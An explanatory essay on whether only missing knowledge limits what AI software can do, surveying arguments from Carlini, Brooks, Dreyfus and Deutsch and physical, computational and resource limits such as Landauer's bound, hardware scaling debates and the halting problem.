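# Is lack of knowledge the only limit on what AI software can do?

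## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some people hold that only a lack of knowledge keeps artificial intelligence (AI) software from doing any given mental task. They argue that a bridge engineer is limited by the strength of steel and a rocket designer by gravity, but a programmer only by what people know. Critics answer that computers are physical machines, that mathematicians have proved some computations impossible, and that the present way of building AI may stop improving before it reaches human ability. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "people just don't know how yet" can stand for several claims.

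A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. An algorithm is the method behind the instructions. Long division, for example, is an algorithm, and a program for it spells out the method in a programming language. People write most programs line by line, but they make a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by training a neural network, a very large arithmetical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a second program feeds text to the network, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction slightly better. Engineers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes out the model's abilities as instructions. This matters for a claim about missing knowledge, because people can know how to train a system to do something without knowing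 how the system does it.

### Towers, balloons and rockets

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a week before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He starts from a comparison that sceptics like. Someone who wants to reach the Moon can build taller and taller towers, and a hot-air balloon will go far higher than any of them, but getting there takes a rocket, which is a different kind of technology. Language models may be the balloon. Carlini used to think so, but he now objects that physics explains why towers and balloons fail, whereas "No such physical law exists for LLMs" (large language models). He writes that critics instead offer lines they expect the models never to cross, and that models have already crossed some of them.

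Carlini argues for wide error bars, not for the claim that only knowledge is missing. He would not be surprised if language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years, or if after five years they had become cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. He still believes that "something fundamental" will get in the way of exponential growth in their abilities. He has "no earthly idea" what it will be, and he admits that he has no evidence for it beyond a general suspicion that anything scaled up across many orders of magnitude runs into unforeseen trouble.

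Carlini also asks who has the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a magic box could do everything a person does, only better, must demonstrate it, and it isn't enough to reply that nobody has proved the box impossible. But if researchers have shown a trend across six orders of magnitude (a millionfold increase in scale) and expect it to hold for another three, the doubter may have to explain why it should stop, though Carlini says he is not sure.

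Taken literally, "no such physical law exists" is a stronger claim than his essay supports. He can vouch only that nobody has named one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had earlier drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same analogy, and his version depends on the difference between those two claims. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, Brooks compares AI research from 1956 onwards to putting people into balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) supplied the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects present-day AI to change as much. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and a hundred years of improvement to aeroplanes will not get anyone there.

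Brooks's main point is "We don't yet know how deep is our gravity well", meaning how strong a pull a craft must overcome to leave. For planets of equal density, surface gravity rises in proportion to the radius, because mass grows with the cube of the radius while the pull at the surface weakens with its square. Brooks reckons that chemical rockets probably could not lift people into orbit from an Earth twice as wide, and might never be enough on one four times as wide. Two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the Earth's gravity.

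This somewhat weakens Carlini's contrast. In 1820 no known law prevented a chemical rocket from reaching the Moon, but on a bigger planet the laws of physics would have prevented it without anyone knowing. People's inability to name a barrier is evidence against one only if they understand the subject well enough to have noticed it. Brooks's analogy is also weak because, as he admits, he held the belief first and then found an analogy to fit it. The analogy helps us imagine a hidden barrier but gives no evidence that one exists, and it assumes the point in dispute, that deep learning is like an aeroplane rather than an early rocket.

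The image is older than both essays. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology of AI research, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus made fun of this definition by writing that the first man up a tree was, by that standard, already making progress towards the Moon. He named no other source for the remark. In a later version, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell relates in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the climber is a monkey and the credit goes to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. The joke may have been Stuart's from the start, since Dreyfus thanked him for suggestions in 1965. The mistake is called the "first-step fallacy", which Mitchell traces to the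 logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

Dreyfus distinguished between two ways progress can falter. It can slow down because each step along a continuum is harder than the last, as when a craft approaches the speed of light. It can also end because the goal does not lie on that path at all, as when a man climbs a tree to reach the moon. Partway through, both look like steady progress. Nearly half a century later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) was still arguing that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed.

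In 1963, Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote something close to Carlini's sentence about physical law. They saw no reason to suppose that programs would never reach human intelligence, since nobody had offered any evidence or argument, "no proof or theorem", that there was an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus answered by imagining the same argument from a fifteenth-century alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. Nobody had a proof against the alchemist, but he would still never have made gold. Dreyfus adds that people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they had stopped doing alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus. This supports both sides, because the goal was possible and the alchemists lacked knowledge, but no amount of skill at alchemy would have reached it.

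### "Pure thought-stuff" and the laws of nature

Software can seem to meet no barriers partly because of how programming feels. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects, the software engineer Fred Brooks lists among the joys of programming the pleasure of working in a medium that resists so little. He compares programmers to poets because their material is "only slightly removed from pure thought-stuff". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, made a similar point in a remark quoted at the start of *Interesting problems*, an essay on computation and physics. He said that natural scientists have to discover the laws of a world that already exists, whereas with computers "we can stuff laws into it and create a world".

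Fred Brooks also meant his phrase as a warning, though people who quote it tend to leave that out. He writes in *The Mythical Man-Month* that all programmers are optimists because they build with thought-stuff and so expect few difficulties. But their thoughts are faulty, he argues, so their programs have bugs. Even if lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, it could be a very large one.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, turned the intuition about software into a principle about all physical transformations. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the newsletter essay *Travelling at the speed of light*, he holds that any conceivable transformation of physical objects, "to be performed in a given time with given resources", is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by people with the right knowledge. He argues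 by contradiction. If no law forbade some transformation, yet technology could never bring it about whatever anybody knew, its permanent absence would be a testable regularity in nature. All regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption.

*Constructor Theory* (2012) is Deutsch's proposal to rebuild physics out of statements about which tasks are possible. He writes there that, under the principle, a possible task may still never happen, either by accident or because people lack the knowledge or wealth for it. He calls a lack of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, meaning that it does not make the task impossible.

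The principle is weaker than it seems. It divides tasks into two categories, but one still has to know the laws to find out which category a task belongs in. The clause about time and resources matters too, because whether a task is possible depends on how much of each is allowed. For example, an aeroplane can cross the Atlantic in an afternoon, but nothing can cross it in a thousandth of a second. The premise that every regularity has an explanation is a philosophical commitment that no experiment has established.

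The principle is also not a forecast. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, Deutsch wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "must be possible", because a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process if it has enough time and memory. By AGI he meant a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, above all the ability to create new explanations. Yet he also wrote that the field "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever", and he expected it to come from philosophy rather than computer science. Deutsch therefore believed that only knowledge was missing, but saw nobody getting closer to it. His assessment of the field dates from 2012, before today's language models, but his argument that AGI is possible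 does not depend on the date.

### What can stop a program

Deutsch's two boxes are too few for the question about AI, because quite different things can keep a program from doing a task.

Some barriers are limits in principle, which no program could pass. Some of these are physical limits. No software can make a video call between London and Sydney without delay, because light takes more than 50 milliseconds to cover the 17,000 kilometres. Others are logical limits. No compression program can shorten every file, because there are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files. At least two of the originals would have to share a shortened version, and nothing could then restore both. This counting argument is a small impossibility theorem, which is a proof that nothing satisfying certain assumptions can meet a certain goal. There are also information limits, where the data leave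 the answer open. If a red shirt and a green one come out the same grey in a black-and-white photograph, no program can tell from the photograph which of them a person was wearing.

A limit of a method, by contrast, stops one class of programs and may not affect others. A spelling checker that only looks up each word in a dictionary will never catch "form" typed for "from", but one that also considers the neighbouring words can. Carlini gives an example from hardware. Physics rules out fitting a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, and this limit on tubes looked like a limit on computers until transistors replaced the tubes.

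There are also resource limits, set by the available time, energy, hardware, data or money. A forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes two days to compute is useless until somebody buys a faster machine. Many resource limits can be eased in this way. Some can hardly be eased at all, because the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem. Computer scientists call such problems intractable. Guessing a random password is an example, since each extra character multiplies the number of possibilities by about 95, the number of printable characters on an ordinary keyboard.

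Missing knowledge is the limit when a program is possible and the resources to build and run it are available, but nobody knows how to write or train it. Such a program is like a tune that any piano could play but nobody has composed. The quickest way to show that a goal is at least possible is an existence proof, a natural or man-made working example. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

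### Where the word "only" comes in

With these terms the argument can be set out step by step.

1. If no software could ever do a task, then a limit in principle forbids it.
2. Nobody has found a limit in principle that forbids software to do the mental tasks people do.
3. So there is no such limit.
4. So some program could do these tasks.
5. Nobody today knows how to write or train that program.
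6. So lack of knowledge is the only thing in the way.

The argument starts from Deutsch's principle, applied to programs with unlimited time and memory. It then moves from "nobody has found a limit" to "there is no limit." Rodney Brooks's gravity well challenges that step, which an existence proof would support far better than a long run of failed searches for a limit. Even if the premise and this step hold, they don't justify the word "only," which first appears in the conclusion. People may lack other things besides knowledge, such as enough time or memory to run a program that is known to exist.

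Any student can write a program that finds a password by trying every combination, so no knowledge is missing. But twenty random characters have about 4 × 10³⁹ combinations, and a machine making a trillion guesses a second could need billions of times the age of the universe to find the right one. For lack of knowledge to be the only limit, the argument must also assume that the unknown program, once somebody finds it, will run with the time and resources people have.

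Training blurs the matter further, because if engineers already have a recipe and lack only ten times the computing power, then they are short of money. Carlini describes much of the progress up to 2025 this way. The most expensive training run of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, while the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions, and he calls the approach "brute force". Deutsch could reply that a shortage of money is also a shortage of knowledge. *Constructor Theory* defines wealth as the set of transformations that someone can perform without generating new knowledge, and says that wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge. This definition protects the claim, but the claim then no longer distinguishes between progress that requires a discovery and progress that requires only more spending.

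### Four readings

So what might a person mean who says that AI could do something and people just don't know how yet?

On its weakest reading, the claim says that some program could do a given task, regardless of cost or date. An existence proof or a sound general argument from physics would settle this in favour, and only a limit in principle could settle it against. The failures of current models are not evidence against this reading. In 1965 Dreyfus concluded that much intelligent activity was beyond digital computers and had to await machines of an entirely different sort. In a later article, *Speaking the language of the computer*, he grants that computers with which people could talk in ordinary language are "not in principle impossible", but doubts that "current techniques" will ever come near producing them.

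A person may also mean that a program could do it with a practical amount of time and memory. That stronger claim needs evidence about how much time and memory the task takes, either measured or proved. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time, memory and randomness a computable problem requires are more than a practical detail, and that they bear on old philosophical questions, including whether machines can think. The whole difficulty may therefore lie in Deutsch's condition of "enough time and memory".

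Carlini and Rodney Brooks really disagree about a separate claim, that today's methods will achieve this. Deutsch's principle doesn't bear on that claim, since one method can fail at a task that another can do easily. The relevant evidence is proofs about the networks that engineers actually use, and experiments that track a particular failure as models grow. If a weakness shrinks with every larger model, it is unlikely to be a limit of the method.

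Lastly, a person may mean that it will happen soon. That depends on rates of progress, budgets and patience. Carlini gives the example of NASA, the American space agency. Its share of the federal budget was 0.1% at its founding in 1958, then grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a Moon base. But the share halved within five years and never recovered. By 2025 nobody had walked on the Moon for half a century, although no law of nature prevented it and people still had ideas about how to go.

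The claim that today's methods will succeed implies that some program can succeed, but the reverse doesn't follow, and many bad arguments assume that it does. Someone defends the weakest reading, which is hard to refute, and then makes plans that depend on the boldest. Critics make the opposite mistake just as often when they list the blunders of current models and conclude that no machine will ever do better.

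Carlini's question about the burden of proof has no single answer for the same reason. The claim that no program could do a task covers all programs, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a theorem, a law or a demonstration that the data are missing. Anyone who says a program could do the task needs an existence proof or something as good. Without adequate support for either claim, we should say we don't know. Those who say that present methods will succeed, or will succeed by some date, are making a prediction. A trend that has held over six orders of magnitude is evidence that it will continue a little further, but that evidence weakens the further they extrapolate. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that nobody can show a research programme to be misguided if its defenders insist on a proof, in advance, that success is impossible. He asked them to look at the promises and results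 instead, which was the right request for a dispute about methods and dates.

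## Is software free of physical limits?

Carlini's remark that no physical law stands in the way of language models needs a qualification, because a program does nothing until a physical machine runs it. A memory chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as the presence or absence of a tiny electric charge. To use the bit, the machine sends a signal along a wire to a processor, which combines it with other bits and usually writes the result over data that is no longer needed. When a program runs, Fred Brooks's "thought-stuff" is made of electrons, silicon and copper. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd starts from the fact that computers are physical systems and concludes that the laws of physics dictate what they can and cannot do.

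So software does have physical limits. It is harder to tell whether any of them would keep today's programs from being improved enough to do the mental tasks that people do. A limit thirty orders of magnitude away makes no practical difference, but an electricity shortage in two years might.

### The cost of forgetting

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical step in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. Lloyd recounts that the guess was wrong and that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the correct rule: only steps that destroy information have this minimum. For each bit lost, the heat is at least

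kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, that comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, and it would cover more than 10²⁰ erasures.

A step destroys information if its input can't be worked out from its output. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always reveals its input, and no minimum applies. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out that ordinary processors destroy information this way, as much as one bit per gate on every tick of the clock.

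Erasing information from a computer's memory produces heat because the microscopic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. The erased information must still exist somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Physicists have since tested Landauer's principle in the laboratory, and *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) notes that the results agreed with it.

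In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way around the bound by showing that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information. One suitable component is the Toffoli gate, which takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Unwanted intermediate results pile up during the computation, so Bennett proposed copying the answer and then running the whole computation backwards, which returns the scratch memory to its blank state without erasing anything.

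Reversible computing takes extra time and memory, and nobody builds commercial processors this way. Today's transistors discharge abruptly and lose most of their stored energy as heat, and engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to avoid that loss. Even so, Landauer's bound limits only computation that erases information.

Reversible machines still have a speed limit. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a clearly distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ steps a second. Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop whose entire mass is converted to usable energy by E = mc², and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then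 has less energy and runs more slowly.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies have used widely, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If every transistor switched at every tick, the chip would make about 1.5 × 10²⁰ switches a second, roughly 10³⁰ times fewer than Lloyd's laptop. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach his limits, however clever designers become.

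### Trying every key

The standard example of physics defeating a program comes from cryptography. Suppose someone wants to read a message locked with a 256-bit key and plans to try every key in turn. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Assume, very generously, that an ordinary computer erases only one bit per key and that testing the key costs nothing. At Landauer's bound, merely counting through the keys takes

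1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules.

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Even if someone captured all of it, collecting enough energy for the computation would take nearly 3 × 10²² years, about two trillion times the age of the universe. Converting matter directly into energy would use up nearly two billion Suns. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of empty space, would cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred, but that amount would still be out of reach.

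This doesn't prove that no computer will ever break such a cipher, although people often present it as proof. Counting is reversible, since anyone who sees an 8 knows that the previous number was 7. A reversible computer could in principle avoid Landauer's limit on energy use and face only the limit on speed. At one operation per key, Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same limit, would need about half a minute. Nobody knows how to build one, but the example shows how much a claim of impossibility depends on assumptions about the machine.

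A quantum computer could also do the search in far fewer steps. With Lov Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996, the number of steps is roughly the square root of the number of keys, here 2¹²⁸ or 3.4 × 10³⁸. If each step erased one bit, the search would take about 10¹⁸ joules, which the Sun emits in three billionths of a second. Energy would no longer rule the search out, but time still might, because the steps have to follow one another and would take 10²² years at a billion a second.

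The largest gap in the argument is that an attacker may not need to try the keys. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Readers can still solve it quickly by hand, because E is the most common letter in English and a one-letter word is probably "a" or "I". Nobody has proved that modern ciphers lack a comparable weakness.

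Physical limits can put a certain amount of computation out of reach for AI, but they rule out a task only if the task needs that much computation. There are reasons to think that intractable problems do, but nobody has derived such a minimum for diagnosing an illness or writing a decent novel.

### Distance, heat and electricity

Engineers reach other limits much sooner, and most of these concern moving information, not processing it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy used by chips made with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The table compares some of these figures with Landauer's bound.

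| Step | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's bound, at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Reading a bit from memory takes more than a billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. It takes over thirty times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so fetching a 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much. A chip that multiplied twice as efficiently but fetched its data in the same way would save hardly any energy.

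Memory has also fallen behind in speed. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine reported that over twenty years processors had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic, while main memory had become only 30 times faster at delivering data. In one of the essay's scenarios, memory limited progress and GPT-5 arrived in 2040. OpenAI released a model with that name in August 2025. A real bottleneck can therefore lead to a bad forecast, although a product's name is weak evidence of the computation behind it, and the essay also offered more hopeful scenarios. Engineers had ways around the bottleneck, and the essay listed some of them, including stacking memory chips in layers beside the processor and using algorithms that fetch each number less often. Stacking traps heat between the layers, and the heat corrupts the stored data.

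The memory limit slows a language model's responses. To produce each new word, or piece of a word, the machine normally has to read the model's adjustable numbers out of memory. The chip designer Reiner Pope, interviewed in StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, describes this reading time as a lower bound on response time. If a model fills one terabyte and the memory delivers five terabytes a second, each word takes at least a fifth of a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Companies spread the model over many chips, which read their parts simultaneously, and they serve many users at once so that each reading produces words for all of them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) report that OpenAI and other leading AI companies are also evaluating alternatives to GPUs, specialised systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq line, for customers who will pay for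 faster answers.

When work is spread over many chips, the speed of light limits how quickly they can exchange data. Light travels 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so it takes about 3,000 ticks to cross a building 500 metres long. Real signals take longer because they pass through cables and switches. This delay matters most in training, where steps must happen in order. A batch of text must pass through the network's layers one after another and then back again, and the next batch has to wait until the system has adjusted the network's numbers.

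Suppose a network has 100 layers and each takes at least 10 microseconds per pass, however many chips share the work. Training on a batch requires a forward and a backward pass, so it takes at least 2 milliseconds, and at most about 4 billion batches fit into three months. More chips can process bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch improves the network very little.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this process to find the largest training run that could finish in three months. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications, that it uses. With the technology of the time, GPUs would start to sit idle for much of the run above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run until then. Special high-speed connections could raise this threshold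 to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, the delays alone would make training infeasible. If training runs kept growing by 4.2 times a year, they would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years and 10³¹ in about seven.

In the model, better hardware connections might raise the 10³¹ FLOP barrier by a factor of a hundred at most. To go further, researchers would need to make larger batches useful or find networks with fewer and wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that this may be quite hard, but that an unexpected change in learning algorithms could invalidate their calculation. The barrier therefore depends on the training method.

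Electric power is the most visible limit but the least fundamental. In the autumn of 2026, SemiAnalysis (2026), a firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that data centres with 60 gigawatts of capacity were under construction, equal to the output of about sixty large nuclear reactors. It expected another 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 but was less sure about 2028. It considered a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction, and such a freeze would be a serious obstacle but not a physical one.

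### Dettmers against Fu

In December 2025, two specialists in making AI run efficiently on hardware took opposite views on how close these nearer limits are. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for compressing neural networks, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He complained that people, particularly around San Francisco, discuss AI as pure ideas and forget that "computation is physical".

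He argues first that a processor can work only on data that is close by, and that a larger memory is slower because its far end is further away. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and moving data takes more by comparison, to the point where memory takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says a manufacturer could easily make a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that its memory could not deliver data fast enough to sustain that rate.

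He then claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance for their price around 2018. The gains since then, he says, came from one-time improvements. For example, chips went from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Each step allowed more operations on the same hardware, but there isn't much left to cut from a 4-bit number. Dettmers also believes that each equal step forward in AI costs several times more than the one before. Better GPUs used to offset this increase, and without them spending has to grow exponentially. He thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, and expected that improvements in how chips work together in racks would run out in 2026 or 2027.

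Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. In Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argues that the industry is wasting most of its existing hardware capacity. Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and chips answering users' questions often use less than 10%. He expects better software and 4-bit training to bring the next tenfold improvement. He also calls existing models a "lagging indicator" because companies trained them on older, smaller clusters than those then being built.

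Meta's figures for Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model from 2025, support Fu's 20% figure. In a forum comment, Vladimir Nesov quotes Meta as getting 390 trillion operations a second from each of 32,000 GPUs while using 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones, so Meta was using about a fifth of the chips' capacity. Measured against the 16-bit maximum, the same rate would be 39%. Part of the apparent waste arose because using 8-bit numbers doubled the theoretical maximum without doubling the useful work.

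That also supports Dettmers, since a main reason arithmetic units sit idle is that data arrives too slowly. Dettmers and Fu largely describe the same fact but disagree over how much of the waiting software can remove. Even perfect software could raise utilization from 20% only fivefold. At the growth rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, a fivefold gain equals a little over one year of progress.

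Dettmers overstates his case on energy. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become at most. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, one 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors and perhaps 3,000, and the wires also have to charge and discharge. From this they estimated a ceiling roughly 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips, aiming only to be right within a factor of ten. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would take about twenty years to reach the ceiling. Dettmers has better support on price. According to the Asterisk essay, the cost of a single transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, so chips could become more efficient without becoming cheaper.

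In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Huang's statement that the model was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. That is about three times as many chips as Meta used for Behemoth, and they are of a newer generation, as Fu had predicted. Huang also said that another 400,000 were coming (The Next Web, 2026). He is not a neutral source, since Nvidia sells OpenAI the chips and invested $30 billion in the company in February.

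If each of those chips did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for three months, the run used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This guess uses round numbers, but it would put Astra at less than a tenth of the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect delays to become a problem.

This shows that scaling had not stopped by the autumn of 2026. It doesn't refute Dettmers, because he said scaling had one or two years left, and the second year ends in December 2027. The fairest test will be whether chips sold after that do more useful work per dollar without using even shorter numbers.

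Bigger clusters may also matter less to progress than either side assumed. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a huge new model in February 2025, talked openly about how hard it had been to train, and shut it down in July. If the model's size did not justify the effort and expense of training it, a limit on size matters less, and progress depends more on better methods.

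The title of Dettmers's essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, claims more than his evidence supports. He defines AGI as a system that can do everything humans do, including physical work, and his case rests partly on cost, because he argues that robots are too expensive to train and not worth the money. If scaling did become unaffordable in 2027, that would be a resource limit on the present approach, and a cheaper approach could still exist. Dettmers also thinks today's systems are useful. In January 2026, he and Fu appeared on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and both recommended giving real work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps. He had by then disclosed that a language model wrote more than 95% of his essay's text from his dictation.

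### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far AI is from those limits. The three researchers work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They measure the distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute". This measure combines hardware and software, so halving the computation needed for a result counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

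| Source of improvement | Estimated room, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with conventional chips, about 6 in all at Landauer's bound |
| Chip production | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, a further 9 with all the Sun's output |

The software figure is the largest for any route on Earth and also the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assume that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each computation in such a model were as useful as one in a brain, the model would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives five factors of ten of possible improvement. They add another four to twelve, arguing that people study for only a small part of their lives, often from poor material, and that evolution is unlikely to have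 found the best possible learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

The two ends of that range differ by a factor of a hundred million. The first part depends on a guess about a model that did not yet exist, and the part added for improving on the brain comes from a study by Davidson that was still unpublished at the time. If the real GPT-6 took about 10²⁷ FLOP, as the rough sum above suggests, the gap with human learning would be a factor of about a thousand, not a hundred thousand. Today's software would then be more efficient than estimated and have less room to improve.

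For chips, the method is simpler. The first two factors of ten come from the 200-fold ceiling of Ho and colleagues. To find the rest, Davidson and colleagues note that an operation on 8-bit numbers takes two of them and produces one, so it loses about 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to cover the steps in between. Landauer's bound then allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, against about 10¹³ in early 2025, a gap of about six and a half factors of ten. This estimate leaves out the wires and the extra energy that a reliable bit requires, so an ordinary, irreversible chip would have to stop well short of that limit. Reversible computing could go further, if someone gets it to work.

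The production figure is based on energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity at the start of 2025. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the whole energy supply by 3,000, which together would be a 300,000-fold increase. Some of that increase is already under way. The 60 gigawatts under construction would use between 1% and 2% of the world's present electricity if they ran all year, although not all of that capacity is for AI.

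Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They deliberately leave out human constraints, and they warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does. The rows add up to 24 factors of ten on Earth and 33 with all the Sun's energy. This total estimates what physics might permit and doesn't account for whether anyone will find the designs or pay for them.

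It also leaves out delay. About 11 of the 24 factors of ten on Earth come from better chips and more of them, and those 11 cover the computing power of all chips together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a single training run hits a barrier at 10³¹ FLOP, only five factors of ten above the largest run of 2024. With today's training methods, most of the extra chips could run more copies of a model or train separate models, but could not help train a single enormous one. Getting past that barrier would take a less sequential training method, which nobody yet knows how to make work and which researchers would have to test on costly hardware.

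## What can no program do, and how much does that rule out?

Some tasks are impossible for a program however much computation it uses, so none of the factors of ten that Davidson and colleagues counted would help with them. Mathematicians found such tasks before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. A program that adds up a column of numbers stops when it reaches the end, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop.

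Running a program and waiting isn't enough to tell whether it will ever stop, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists, and a checker that could tell whether any program will stop would settle the question.

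In 1937 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such checker can exist. In modern terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. It takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops at once.
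4. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way.
5. So there is no perfect checker.

The proof covers every program, including any AI anyone ever writes. It doesn't depend on the computer's speed, the programming language or the programmer's talent.

Turing ruled out a single checker that can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. But for any particular program, some checker gives the right answer. The program either stops or doesn't, so a "checker" that always prints the same answer can be right about it, though somebody still has to know which answer to build in.

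The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without any new input, it will repeat itself forever. A larger computer could therefore determine whether the smaller one's program ever stops by following it for about 2ⁿ steps. This is possible in principle, but even one kilobyte of memory would require about 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps, far too many to carry out in practice.

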